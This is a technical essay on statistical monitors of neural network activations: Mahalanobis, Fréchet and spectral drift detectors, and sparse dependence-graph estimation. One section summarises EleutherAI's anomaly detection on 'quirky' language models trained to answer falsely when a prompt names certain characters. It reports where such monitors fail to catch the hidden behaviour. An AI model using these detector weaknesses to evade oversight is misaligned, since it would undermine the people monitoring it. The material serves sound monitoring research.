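Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, used Mahalanobis distances to decide when a detector of synthetic speech needs human review. The detector turns each recording into an embedding of 1,024 numbers before classifying it as genuine or fake. From the training data, they estimated the mean and covariance of the embeddings separately for genuine and fake recordings, which gives each new recording two distances, one to each class.

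The team set a threshold for each distance at the 95th percentile of the training recordings' distances. A recording within only one threshold is familiar, and the system accepts the detector's decision. A recording outside both thresholds is novel, and one within both is ambiguous. The monitor raises an alert for novel and ambiguous recordings and sends them to a reviewer. It needs no labels for new recordings.

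Inverting a covariance matrix of this size is difficult. In the embeddings, a few directions contained most of the variance and many had almost none. Dividing by a variance close to zero makes a tiny deviation look enormous, and the monitor may then raise an alert on nearly everything. Prokeš and colleagues therefore used shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple one that has equal variances and no correlations:

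$$\hat\Sigma = (1 - \alpha)\, \Sigma + \alpha \lambda I$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. (Shrinkage pulls the covariances towards zero without making them exactly zero, whereas sparse methods do produce exact zeros.)

They chose $\alpha = 0.9$, which multiplies every covariance between two coordinates by 0.1. In the chain of three units, this would reduce the correlation of 0.8 to 0.08. The distances of (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) would change from 1.1 and 4.4 to 1.6 and 1.8, so the monitor would hardly use the correlations. The effect is less extreme in real embeddings, where a direction with many times the average variance still has some influence after shrinkage. Even so, the final monitor must rely much more on plain distance from the two means than the name "Mahalanobis" suggests.

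The team tested four detectors, one for each pairing of two classifier designs (AASIST and MHFA) with two training sets. The table shows some of the results, where "accepted fakes" are deepfakes that the system accepts as genuine without an alert.

| Detector and training set | Test recordings | Alerts | Accepted fakes, without monitor | Accepted fakes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9% | 3.20% | 0.00% |
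| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0% | 5.49% | 0.22% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 78.0% | 32.28% | 0.02% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 99.7% | 59.43% | 0.15% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 79.5% | 61.72% | 0.02% |

Any system that sends most recordings to a reviewer will accept few fakes, so it is fairer to compare the monitor with one that raises the same number of alerts at random. For the MHFA detector on ASVspoof 2019, random alerts on 21% of recordings would leave about 4.3% of fakes accepted, while the real monitor left 0.22%. On In-the-Wild, a collection of more realistic recordings, random alerts would leave about 13%, while the monitor left 0.02%. Both are large improvements over random alerts. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on ASVspoof 2019, however, random alerts would leave about 0.18% and the monitor left 0.15%, so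 nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from reviewing 99.7% of the recordings.

Alerts were also frequent when the training and test recordings came from the same benchmark. Prokeš and colleagues found that both genuine and fake recordings had shifted away from the training data, probably because the ASVspoof 5 test set has more varied codecs and recording conditions. Such an alert may be harmless, but someone still has to review the recording.

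The effect of shrinkage depended on the detector's design. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, shrinkage cut the alert rate on ASVspoof 5 recordings from 49.3% to 23.2%. For the MHFA detector trained on the same data, shrinkage raised the alert rate on ASVspoof 2019 from 9.4% to 21.0% and lowered the share of accepted fakes from 0.94% to 0.22%. An operator would need to tune the amount of shrinkage for each network.

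### Anomaly detection in quirky language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has run the most detailed tests of covariance-based detection in language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly if a prompt mentions a character such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it mentions a character such as Bob. In one task, the prompt asks whether a character thinks that a city's population exceeds some number. The detector has to identify the Bob prompts from the model's activations, without any labelled examples of them.

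The team fitted the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with Alice-like and Bob-like names. None of the test names appeared in the trusted data. In an earlier version of the task, every prompt used the name Alice or Bob, so a detector could do well by picking up the name. The change in difficulty also tests whether a detector wrongly flags hard Alice questions, which differ from the trusted data in a harmless way.

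The simplest detector scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted data. A more elaborate one, called quantum entropy, also uses the covariance of the test batch. It first applies a whitening transformation, which rescales and rotates activations so that the trusted data has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. It then computes the covariance of the whitened test data and finds the direction with the largest variance. An input's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction.

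The three-unit chain shows why this can help. When the correlation between units 1 and 3 rises to 0.8, the whitened test data has variances of 1.44, 1 and 0.56 along its principal directions. These add up to 3, which is why the average squared Mahalanobis distance didn't change. But the variance of 1.44 stands out when we look at each direction separately, and quantum entropy gives that direction extra weight.

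The table gives AUROCs for both scores, combined across layers, for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hemisphere contains questions about the location of cities, NLI contains questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ contains science questions.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
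| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| NLI | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Average over tasks | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Both scores were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama's other tasks the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance or worse. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had not properly learned the two behaviours on NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, which left little anomaly to detect. SciQ was also flawed because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and more than 99% were "false" in the test data.

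The Mahalanobis distance failed on Population and Sentiment, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.54, even though Llama had learned both behaviours. In a progress report on the Llama experiments, EleutherAI concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. The group put the work aside for the time being.

Using statistics of the whole test batch helped on average. On Llama, quantum entropy raised the average from 0.74 to 0.79, and almost half of that gain came from Sentiment. On Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 0.936. Johnston and colleagues reported an average of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance, and EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871, so the gain on Mistral was between 0.07 and 0.12. However, the operator has to collect a batch before scoring any of it, which delays detection.

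Most of quantum entropy's advantage probably does not come from measuring a change in dependence. If a batch mixes Alice and Bob prompts whose average activations differ, the mixture has extra variance along the line between the two averages. That line can then be the direction of largest variance, even if Alice and Bob prompts have identical covariances.

EleutherAI's measurements fit this explanation. For each task and layer, the team divided the squared distance between the mean Alice activations and the mean Bob activations by the total variance. This ratio predicted very well how successful the Mahalanobis distance was. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. So the detectors worked mainly when the two behaviours had clearly different mean activations, which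 a much simpler comparison could also have found.

The experiments with SAE latents suggest the same thing. On Llama, a score that treated all latents as independent had an average AUROC of 0.729. Another score, which counted the active latents that had never been active on the trusted data, averaged 0.737. The Mahalanobis distance on the original activations, with the full covariance matrix, reached 0.741. This comparison doesn't isolate what covariances add, because the units changed as well. A better test would compare a full and a diagonal covariance matrix on the same units. But the results do suggest that an operator who monitors latents can detect shifts about as well without estimating millions of covariances.

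Methods that measured something other than activations sometimes worked on tasks where covariance failed. On the NLI task with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 in EleutherAI's earlier report. Johnston and colleagues reached 0.96 with attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one of its attention heads produced a different output. Attribution was less accurate on most other tasks, and combining it with activations did not improve results overall.

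### Comparing the windows' covariances directly

To test whether the covariance has changed, an operator can estimate it in both windows and measure the difference. The Fréchet distance does this for two Gaussian distributions and also includes any difference in their means. With means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, its square is

$$D^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

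where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term is zero if the covariances are equal and positive otherwise. DriftLens, a drift detector by Greco and co-authors, applies this distance to the embeddings of deep networks.

For the change in the three-unit chain, the means are equal and the squared Fréchet distance is 0.031, the same value that moving one unit's mean by 0.18 standard deviations would give. So the Fréchet distance responds to a change that left the average squared Mahalanobis distance at exactly 3. An operator cannot tell from the Fréchet distance alone whether the means or the covariances have changed, but can find out by reporting the mean and covariance terms separately.

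Chance variation makes the changed correlation hard to detect. With 3,584 independent units of variance 1 and 1,000 inputs in each window, the difference between the two sample means makes the first term about 7.2 on average, even if nothing has changed. Subtracting this average doesn't solve the problem, because the term also varies by about 0.17 from one pair of windows to the next, more than five times the effect of the changed correlation.

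As with pairwise correlations, a threshold set from trusted windows would miss a small change in a few units. The operator could reduce the noise by first projecting the activations onto a few dozen principal components, but the monitor would then miss changes in the directions that the projection removes.

### Tracking the spectrum of a covariance matrix

Another way to simplify a covariance matrix is to keep only its spectrum, the list of its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. If all units vary independently and have the same variance, the true eigenvalues are all equal. If many units vary together, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

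*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the spectrum to detect hallucinations (invented answers) and OOD prompts while a language model generates text. It records activations from several layers at each token and keeps the most recent $N$ tokens in a sliding window. This window covers part of a single response, unlike a test window of many inputs. The method computes 22 features from the covariance of these activations, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between successive ones, and the entropy of the spectrum, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions.

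Some of the features compare the spectrum with what pure noise would produce. Equal true eigenvalues become unequal when we estimate them from a small sample. If $d$ units are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then for large matrices the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie between

$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2 \left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives this range and the shape of the distribution within it. With 4,096 units of variance 1 and 30 tokens, the nonzero eigenvalues would lie between about 114 and 161, and the other 4,066 would be zero. An eigenvalue far above 161 suggests that many units vary together. EigenTrack uses two measures of the distance between the observed spectrum and the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

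The features from successive windows then go into a small recurrent network, which processes them in order and outputs a risk score. Ettori and colleagues trained this network on labelled examples of normal and anomalous responses. For OOD detection, normal prompts came from WebQuestions, a set of general questions, and OOD prompts from EurLex, a collection of European legal texts. With the best type of recurrent network, the AUROC ranged from 0.855 for a LLaMa model with 1 billion parameters to 0.958 for LLaVa 7B, which also takes images. For hallucination detection, the AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 across the seven models.

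*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) compares EigenTrack with other hallucination detectors. On LLaMa 7B, EigenTrack had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.871 for LapEigvals, another spectral method, and 0.861 for HaloScope. A window of about 25 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed. EigenTrack's AUROC rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off, so it could give a warning well before the end of a response.

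EigenTrack's recurrent network was trained with labelled examples of legal text and only had to distinguish that text from general questions, so these AUROCs do not measure how well it would detect an unfamiliar shift. A drift monitor has no labelled examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet. An operator could drop the classifier and compare the 22 features between a reference window and a test window without labels, but the published AUROCs would not apply to that version.

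It is also unclear how far the features measure correlation. Ettori and colleagues calculate the covariance without subtracting each unit's mean over the window. They argue that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, already centres the activations. But layer normalisation centres each token's activations across units, which doesn't remove each unit's mean across tokens. Units that are always strongly active can therefore produce a large leading eigenvalue without varying together. The leading eigenvalues also grow when all activations become larger, so part of the signal could come from the overall size of the activations.

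Ettori and colleagues found that factual responses were further from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution than hallucinated ones, which fits their hypothesis that normal processing has more structure. This noise baseline assumes independent observations, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. This matters less for EigenTrack than for a formal test, because its recurrent network learns from data how large a distance is normal.

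A monitor that keeps only the eigenvalues also loses information about which units vary together. In the example of two clusters that move from one pair of opposite corners of a square to the other, the correlation changes from +1 to −1. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0 both before and after the move, so every feature computed from the eigenvalues stays the same. To detect this change, the monitor would also have to track the eigenvectors, which give the directions of the variance, or the individual entries of the matrix.

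## How is a sparse graph of conditional dependence estimated?

Unlike the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, a dependence graph records which units are linked. For Gaussian activations, two units share an edge exactly when their entry in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is nonzero. Other distributions need other estimators or a more cautious reading of the edges. With thousands of units, inverting the sample covariance of a window and drawing an edge for every nonzero entry fails, because the inverse often doesn't exist, and when it does, it has no zeros.

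### Why inverting the sample covariance fails

A thousand inputs can vary in at most 999 directions around their mean. If the operator monitors 4,096 units, the sample covariance has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions. Inverting the matrix would require dividing by these zeros.

The sample covariance matrix can be inverted when there are more inputs than units, but the inverse may still be inaccurate. Suppose the 4,096 units are independent with variance 1, and the window has 8,192 inputs. The true eigenvalues all equal 1, but by the Marchenko–Pastur law the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so those of the inverse range from about 0.34 to 11.7. The diagonal entries of the inverse are about 2 instead of 1. The reciprocal of a diagonal entry is the variance left in a unit once the others are known, so about half of each unit's variance appears to be predictable from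 the other units, even though they are independent.

Each unit we condition on reduces the effective sample size by one. For Gaussian data, a partial correlation estimated from 5,000 inputs, given 4,094 other units, is therefore about as noisy as an ordinary correlation estimated from 906 inputs.

Shrinkage, which the deepfake-speech monitor used, solves the first problem because it raises every zero eigenvalue above zero. With a weight of 0.1 on the identity matrix and an average variance of 1, every eigenvalue is at least 0.1, so no eigenvalue of the inverse exceeds 10.

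But shrinkage doesn't produce a sparse graph, and it can even make zero partial correlations nonzero. In the chain of three units, the same weight lowers the correlation between neighbours from 0.8 to 0.72 and between the two ends from 0.64 to 0.576. The path through unit 2 now accounts for only 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518 of that 0.576, so units 1 and 3 have a partial correlation of 0.12 when the true value is zero.

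### The graphical lasso

To get exact zeros, an estimator can put a price on every nonzero entry. The graphical lasso chooses the positive definite matrix $K$ that maximises

$$\log\det K - \text{tr}(SK) - \rho \sum_{i \neq j} |K_{ij}|$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance and $\rho$ is the penalty. Apart from constants, the first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood per observation:

- $\log\det K$ is larger when the fitted distribution is more tightly concentrated.
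- $\text{tr}(SK)$ is the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the data under the fitted distribution. It grows if the fitted distribution is too tight for the data.
- The last term charges for the absolute size of each off-diagonal entry.

Without the penalty, the maximum is at $K = S^{-1}$ if $S$ is invertible. If $S$ has a direction with no variance, a maximum exists only because of the penalty. Without it, narrowing the fitted distribution in that direction would keep raising the first term without changing the second.

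The penalty uses absolute values because they give exact zeros and keep the problem convex, which makes it easy to solve. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) point out in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* that a penalty on the $q$-th power of the coefficients' absolute values gives exact zeros only if $q$ is at most 1 and a convex problem only if $q$ is at least 1, so only $q = 1$ gives both.

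The penalty weight $\rho$ limits how far the fitted covariance $W = K^{-1}$ can differ from the sample covariance. The difference is exactly $\rho$ for two units joined by an edge and at most $\rho$ for two units that are not. The graphical lasso therefore leaves out an edge if the rest of the graph already reproduces the pair's sample covariance to within $\rho$.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, gave a fast algorithm for this problem, known as block coordinate descent because it updates one row and column at a time. Up to a rescaling of the coefficients, it works as follows:

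1. Start with $W = S$. (Friedman and colleagues also penalise the diagonal of $K$, so they add $\rho$ to the diagonal of $W$.) The diagonal stays fixed from here on.
2. Pick a unit $j$. Let $V$ be the current fitted covariance of all the other units, and $s$ the sample covariances between them and unit $j$.
3. Fit a penalised regression of unit $j$ on the others. To do this, cycle through the coefficients and replace each one by $\beta_k = T(s_k - \sum_{m \neq k} V_{km}\beta_m,\ \rho)\,/\,V_{kk}$ until they settle. The function $T(x, \rho)$ moves $x$ towards zero by $\rho$, and returns exactly zero if $x$ is smaller than $\rho$ in absolute value.
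4. Replace the covariances of unit $j$ in $W$ by $V\beta$.
5. Move to the next unit, and keep going round until $W$ stops changing.
6. Compute the precision matrix. Its diagonal entry for unit $j$ is $K_{jj} = 1/(W_{jj} - \beta^\top V \beta)$, and its other entries in that row are $-K_{jj}\beta$.

The exact zeros come from the function $T$ in step 3.

We can run this by hand on the three-unit chain, using the true covariance matrix as $S$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The regression of unit 1 gives a coefficient of 0.7 on unit 2 and 0 on unit 3, which correctly identifies unit 2 as its only neighbour. The regression of unit 2 gives equal coefficients on units 1 and 3, and sets its fitted correlation with each to 0.7. When the algorithm reaches unit 3, the fitted correlation between units 1 and 3 through unit 2 is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while their true correlation is 0.64. The gap of 0.15 is larger than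 $\rho$, so the algorithm adds an edge between them, and further rounds don't remove it.

This edge is false, and noise cannot have caused it, since we gave the algorithm the true covariance. The penalty weakened the two real links, and the false edge partly compensates for this. The table shows the solution for several penalties.

| Penalty | Fitted correlation of neighbours | Partial correlation, units 1 and 2 | Partial correlation, units 1 and 3 |
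|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only penalties from 0.6 up to just under 0.8 give the right graph, and they shrink the neighbours' correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 or less. Smaller penalties produce the false edge. This edge weakens as the penalty approaches zero, so the estimated matrix converges to the right one even though the set of edges doesn't. A monitor that compares the values of the matrix entries would therefore be less affected than one that counts edges.

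### One regression per unit

The nodewise lasso, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed before the graphical lasso existed, avoids the problem in this example. It rests on the fact that regressing a unit on all the others gives nonzero coefficients only for its neighbours in the graph. For each unit $a$, with observations $x_a$, it finds the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x_a - X\theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_b |\theta_b|$$

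where $X$ holds the $n$ observations of the other units. The units with nonzero coefficients are the estimated neighbours of $a$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend scaling all units to the same variance first, since otherwise the result depends on the units' scales.

For units $a$ and $b$, the coefficient of $b$ in $a$'s regression can be zero while the coefficient of $a$ in $b$'s regression is not. The "and" rule puts an edge between the units if both coefficients are nonzero, while the "or" rule requires only one.

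For the three-unit chain with its true covariance, the nodewise lasso finds the right graph for every penalty between 0 and 1.6 because each regression uses the original correlations. The graphical lasso's first regression was also nodewise and correct, and its false edge appeared only after the algorithm had replaced some sample correlations with shrunken ones.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on a simulated graph of 1,000 units and 1,747 edges, in which no unit had more than four neighbours. From 600 observations, it found 1,109 of the edges and added only 2 false ones. Both rules gave these totals when their penalties were matched, but they agreed on only 907 of the correct edges. Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe such differences as quite small in their experience, but a monitor that used one rule for the reference window and the other for the test window would have reported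 hundreds of edge changes even if the data had stayed the same.

The nodewise lasso gives a graph but no precision matrix. Ambroise and colleagues note that the separate regressions might not be consistent with any single joint distribution. To estimate the strength of each link as well, an operator can refit a Gaussian model with the estimated edges.

CLIME (Cai, Liu and Luo, 2011) estimates the precision matrix directly. It finds the matrix $K$ with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which every entry of $SK$ is within a tolerance $\lambda$ of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix. Each column of $K$ is found by solving a separate linear program, so the two estimates for a pair of variables can differ. CLIME keeps the one with the smaller absolute value.

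### When does the estimated graph match the true one?

Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, proved the main guarantee for the graphical lasso. With probability approaching 1, it recovers every edge and its sign, with no false edges, under three conditions:

- The number of independent observations is at least a constant times $d^2 \log p$. Here $p$ is the number of units and $d$ is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the precision matrix, which is one more than the largest number of neighbours.
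- Every true edge has a precision entry of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log p / n}$.
- The covariance satisfies a condition called irrepresentability.

The logarithm makes the method attractive for large networks, because going from 1,000 to 4,096 units raises $\log p$ only from 6.9 to 8.3. The number of neighbours matters far more. With 4,096 units and at most four neighbours each, $d^2 \log p$ is about 208, but a single unit with 99 neighbours raises it to about 83,000. Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues point out in *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models* (2017) that many real networks have such highly connected nodes, or hubs. In a language model, a latent that is active on most inputs might be a hub.

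These figures can't be used as sample sizes because they leave out an enormous constant. For units of variance 1, the formula that Ravikumar and colleagues prove requires more than 3.5 billion observations for 1,000 units with up to four neighbours each. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated a graph of that size and found most of its edges from 600 observations. They used the nodewise lasso and missed over a third of the edges, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirement grows, but an operator would have to find the actual number by simulation.

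The logarithm also requires tails not much heavier than a Gaussian's. If we know only that the eighth moments are bounded, the guarantee needs the number of observations to grow at least in proportion to $d^2 p$.

Irrepresentability limits how strongly the pairs without an edge may be related to the pairs with one. For the three-unit chain with a correlation of $r$ between neighbours, the condition is $r^2 + 2r < 1$, so $r$ must be below 0.41. The correlation of 0.8 is far above this limit. Ravikumar and colleagues discuss a graph of four units in which every pair except 1 and 4 has an edge. Units 2 and 3 have a correlation of zero, and the other pairs with an edge all have the same positive correlation. Once that correlation exceeds about 0.23, the graphical lasso fails to recover the graph at any sample size.

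The nodewise lasso has a corresponding condition, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann call neighbourhood stability. It always holds for graphs without cycles, such as the chain. It is close to necessary, since when the quantity it bounds exceeds 1, the probability of avoiding false neighbours goes to zero as the data grow. The known sample-size requirement for the nodewise lasso grows with $d$ instead of the graphical lasso's $d^2$, although Ravikumar and colleagues suspect the square is an artefact of their proof. CLIME doesn't need irrepresentability, but recovering the edges requires an extra step that sets small entries to zero.

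Nobody can check irrepresentability on real activations, because it depends on the true graph. Correlations above 0.41 are surely common among thousands of units, so I would treat the edge list from a graphical lasso as a description of the data rather than the true graph.

### Choosing the penalty

Cross-validation is the usual way to set the penalty. The analyst fits the model to nine-tenths of the data, measures how well it predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this for several penalties. Friedman and colleagues tried this on measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells. Prediction was best with no penalty, which leaves every possible edge in the graph, because weak edges don't harm prediction when there is so much data and so few variables.

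Good prediction and a correct graph are different goals. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove this for a simple case in which all units are independent except for one correlated pair. If we choose the penalty that predicts best, the probability of getting the wrong neighbours for a unit in that pair goes to 1 as the number of units and observations grows. The best penalty for prediction is small, because a large one would weaken the real link, and a small penalty lets in false neighbours. They propose a larger one:

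$$\lambda = \frac{2\hat\sigma_a}{\sqrt{n}}\, z\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2p^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of unit $a$, and $z(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of falsely joining two unconnected parts of the graph is at most $\alpha$, but false edges can still occur within a connected part. For 4,096 units of variance 1, 1,000 inputs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the penalty is about 0.375, and an otherwise isolated pair of units needs a sample correlation above 0.19 to get an edge.

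The extended Bayesian information criterion (extended BIC) scores a whole graph by taking twice its log-likelihood and subtracting $\log n + 4\gamma \log p$ for each edge. The analyst sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and selects the graph with the highest score. With the same numbers and $\gamma = 0.5$, the amount subtracted is about 23.5 per edge, so adding an edge between an isolated pair raises the score if their correlation is above 0.15. On the three-unit chain, the right graph would score highest as long as the candidates include it and the analyst refits each candidate without a penalty, because the triangle fits no better than the chain and has one more edge.

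Stability selection fits the graph to many random halves of the data and keeps the edges that appear in at least, say, 80% of the fitted graphs. This suits a drift monitor because it also shows how much the graph varies when nothing has changed. But a stable edge can still be false. For example, the graphical lasso's extra edge in the chain would appear in nearly every fitted graph if the window were large.

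The penalty can also vary between pairs of units. Ambroise and colleagues sort the units into groups while estimating the graph, and penalise edges within a group less than edges between groups.

With any method, the penalty should depend on the window size. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula, the penalty doubles when the window is a quarter as large. If the test window is smaller than the reference window, its graph will tend to have fewer edges even when both come from the same distribution, so using windows of equal size and one fixed penalty is simplest.

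### The cost with thousands of units

A graph of 4,096 units has 8,386,560 possible edges. In 2007, Friedman and colleagues solved problems with 1,000 units in about a minute on an ordinary computer. In their dense test case, increasing the number of units from 200 to 400 made the computation take nearly eight times as long, which suggests that the time grows with the cube of the number of units. At that rate, 4,096 units would have taken a little over an hour on the same machine, and the 16,384 latents of a small SAE would have taken about three days.

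So a single fit is practical on modern hardware. But cross-validation with 10 folds and 20 penalty values takes 200 fits, and a monitor has to repeat the estimate for every new window. The nodewise lasso took about a third of the time in the same tests, and its regressions can run in parallel.

Block decomposition can reduce the computation without changing the answer. Suppose we link every two units whose sample covariance exceeds the penalty $\rho$ in absolute value. If the units fall into separate groups, the graphical lasso's solution has no edges between the groups, and we can solve each group on its own. This follows from the rule that if two units have no edge between them, their fitted covariance may differ from their sample covariance by at most $\rho$. Splitting 4,096 units into 16 equal groups would cut the computation by a factor of 256 if it grows with the cube of the number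 of units. But if nearly all pairs of units have a correlation of 0.5, for example because they all respond to the language of the prompt, the units stay in one group until the penalty exceeds 0.5.

Pre-screening discards units or pairs before fitting. An operator might drop latents that are almost never active, or allow edges only between pairs with a noticeable correlation. The second rule can lose real edges. In the four-unit graph above, units 2 and 3 have an edge although their correlation is exactly zero. Dropping units also changes the graph among the remaining units.

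### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

All these methods assume that most pairs of units have no edge. Whether that is true depends on the coordinates in which we write the activations. For example, two independent units with variances of 1 and 4 have no edge between them. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a variance of 2.5 and their correlation is 0.6, so the graph of the same data now has an edge.

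In high dimensions, rotation can also spread dependence across so many pairs that each edge becomes too weak to detect. Suppose each of 4,096 units has four neighbours, with partial correlations of 0.245 as in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation. After a random rotation, nearly every pair has an edge, and a typical partial correlation is about 0.008. By the correlation cut-off in their penalty formula, an estimator would need roughly 600,000 inputs to detect an edge that weak. From 1,000 inputs, a sparse estimator would probably return an almost empty graph, although the units are as dependent as before.

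This matters for the residual stream, whose coordinates may be close to arbitrary. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match can leave the network's computation nearly unchanged. Neurons in an MLP block are more plausible as natural units, because the network applies a nonlinearity to each one separately. SAE latents are another option, but their sparse activity doesn't guarantee a sparse graph, since each latent might be active on 1% of inputs and still depend on hundreds of others.

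Principal component analysis rotates the data so that the sample covariance becomes diagonal (Cavallo, Rey and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Precision Neural Networks*). The components of the reference window are therefore uncorrelated, and their estimated graph has no edges at any penalty. If the operator applies the same rotation to the test window, any clear edge there indicates that the covariance has changed. This can work well as an alarm, but it is a covariance test, and the graph does not show which of the original units are linked.

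### Common causes outside the monitored set

A hidden common cause, such as the language of the prompt, also makes the graph dense. Waldorp and Marsman give a formula for the strength of the resulting edges. If each unit is the sum of the hidden variable and independent noise, both with variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and a partial correlation of $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of monitored units. The partial correlation is 0.33 for three units, 0.01 for a hundred and 0.00024 for 4,096. The edges weaken as more units are monitored because the other units give a more precise estimate of the hidden variable, but they never reach zero.

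Given the exact covariance matrix, the graphical lasso would return all 8.4 million edges for any penalty below the covariance shared by every pair. With a finite sample, it would return a more or less arbitrary subset of them.

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, proposed a remedy that splits the precision matrix into two parts. If $H$ stands for the hidden variables and $O$ for the observed units, the precision matrix of the observed units alone is

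$$K_{\text{observed}} = K_O - K_{OH} K_H^{-1} K_{HO}$$

The first part, $K_O$, describes the links that remain once the hidden variables are known, and it may be sparse. The second part describes the effect of the hidden variables. Its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is at most the number of hidden variables. So the method estimates a sparse matrix $A$ and a low-rank matrix $L$ by maximising

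$$\log\det(A - L) - \text{tr}\big(S(A - L)\big) - \lambda\big(\gamma \lVert A \rVert_1 + \text{tr}(L)\big)$$

where $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Penalising the trace of $L$ keeps its rank low, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two penalties.

The example with one hidden variable shows why the split works. For 4,096 units, the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix have a total absolute size of about 4,094. The same pattern, written as a low-rank matrix, has a trace of just under 1. Unless $\gamma$ is very small, the penalty is much smaller when the pattern is assigned to $L$, which leaves $A$ without edges.

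Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied both methods to the monthly returns of 84 large American companies over 216 months. The ordinary sparse model had 646 edges. The new method found five hidden variables and 135 edges, including Apple–Dell and AT&T–Verizon. It also fit the sample covariance more closely, with a KL divergence of 17.7 against 44.4, and used fewer parameters (639 against 730). They measured the fit on the data used for estimation, so this doesn't show that the model would describe new months better. Still, share prices that move with the whole market seem a fair analogy for activations that vary with the language or topic of a prompt.

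The remedy needs more data than the graphical lasso. Its proof assumes at least twice as many observations as units (8,192 inputs for 4,096 units), whereas the graphical lasso's requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. *Discussion* (2012), a published comment on the method, raises the question of whether it does nearly as well as the graphical lasso when there are no hidden variables. An operator who knows that language is the likely cause can more simply log the language of each prompt and estimate a separate graph for each language.

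The two parts can be separated only if no unit has too many direct neighbours and each hidden variable affects many units. A hidden variable that affects only two units produces the same covariance as an edge between them. The language of a prompt probably affects enough units to meet the second condition, but a narrow topic that activates three or four SAE latents does not, and the method would record it as edges among those latents.

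## What goes wrong when activations are not Gaussian?

If the activations are not Gaussian, a zero in the precision matrix rules out only a linear relation between two units, given the others. It does not guarantee conditional independence, as it would for Gaussian activations. The graph can therefore omit an edge between two units that are strongly related, or include one between units that have no direct relation.

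Rossell and Zwiernik (2020), in *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs*, describe a data set of aircraft in which speed and wingspan are strongly related but almost uncorrelated. Wingspan increases with speed among regular aircraft but decreases with speed among very fast military ones, and the two trends cancel.

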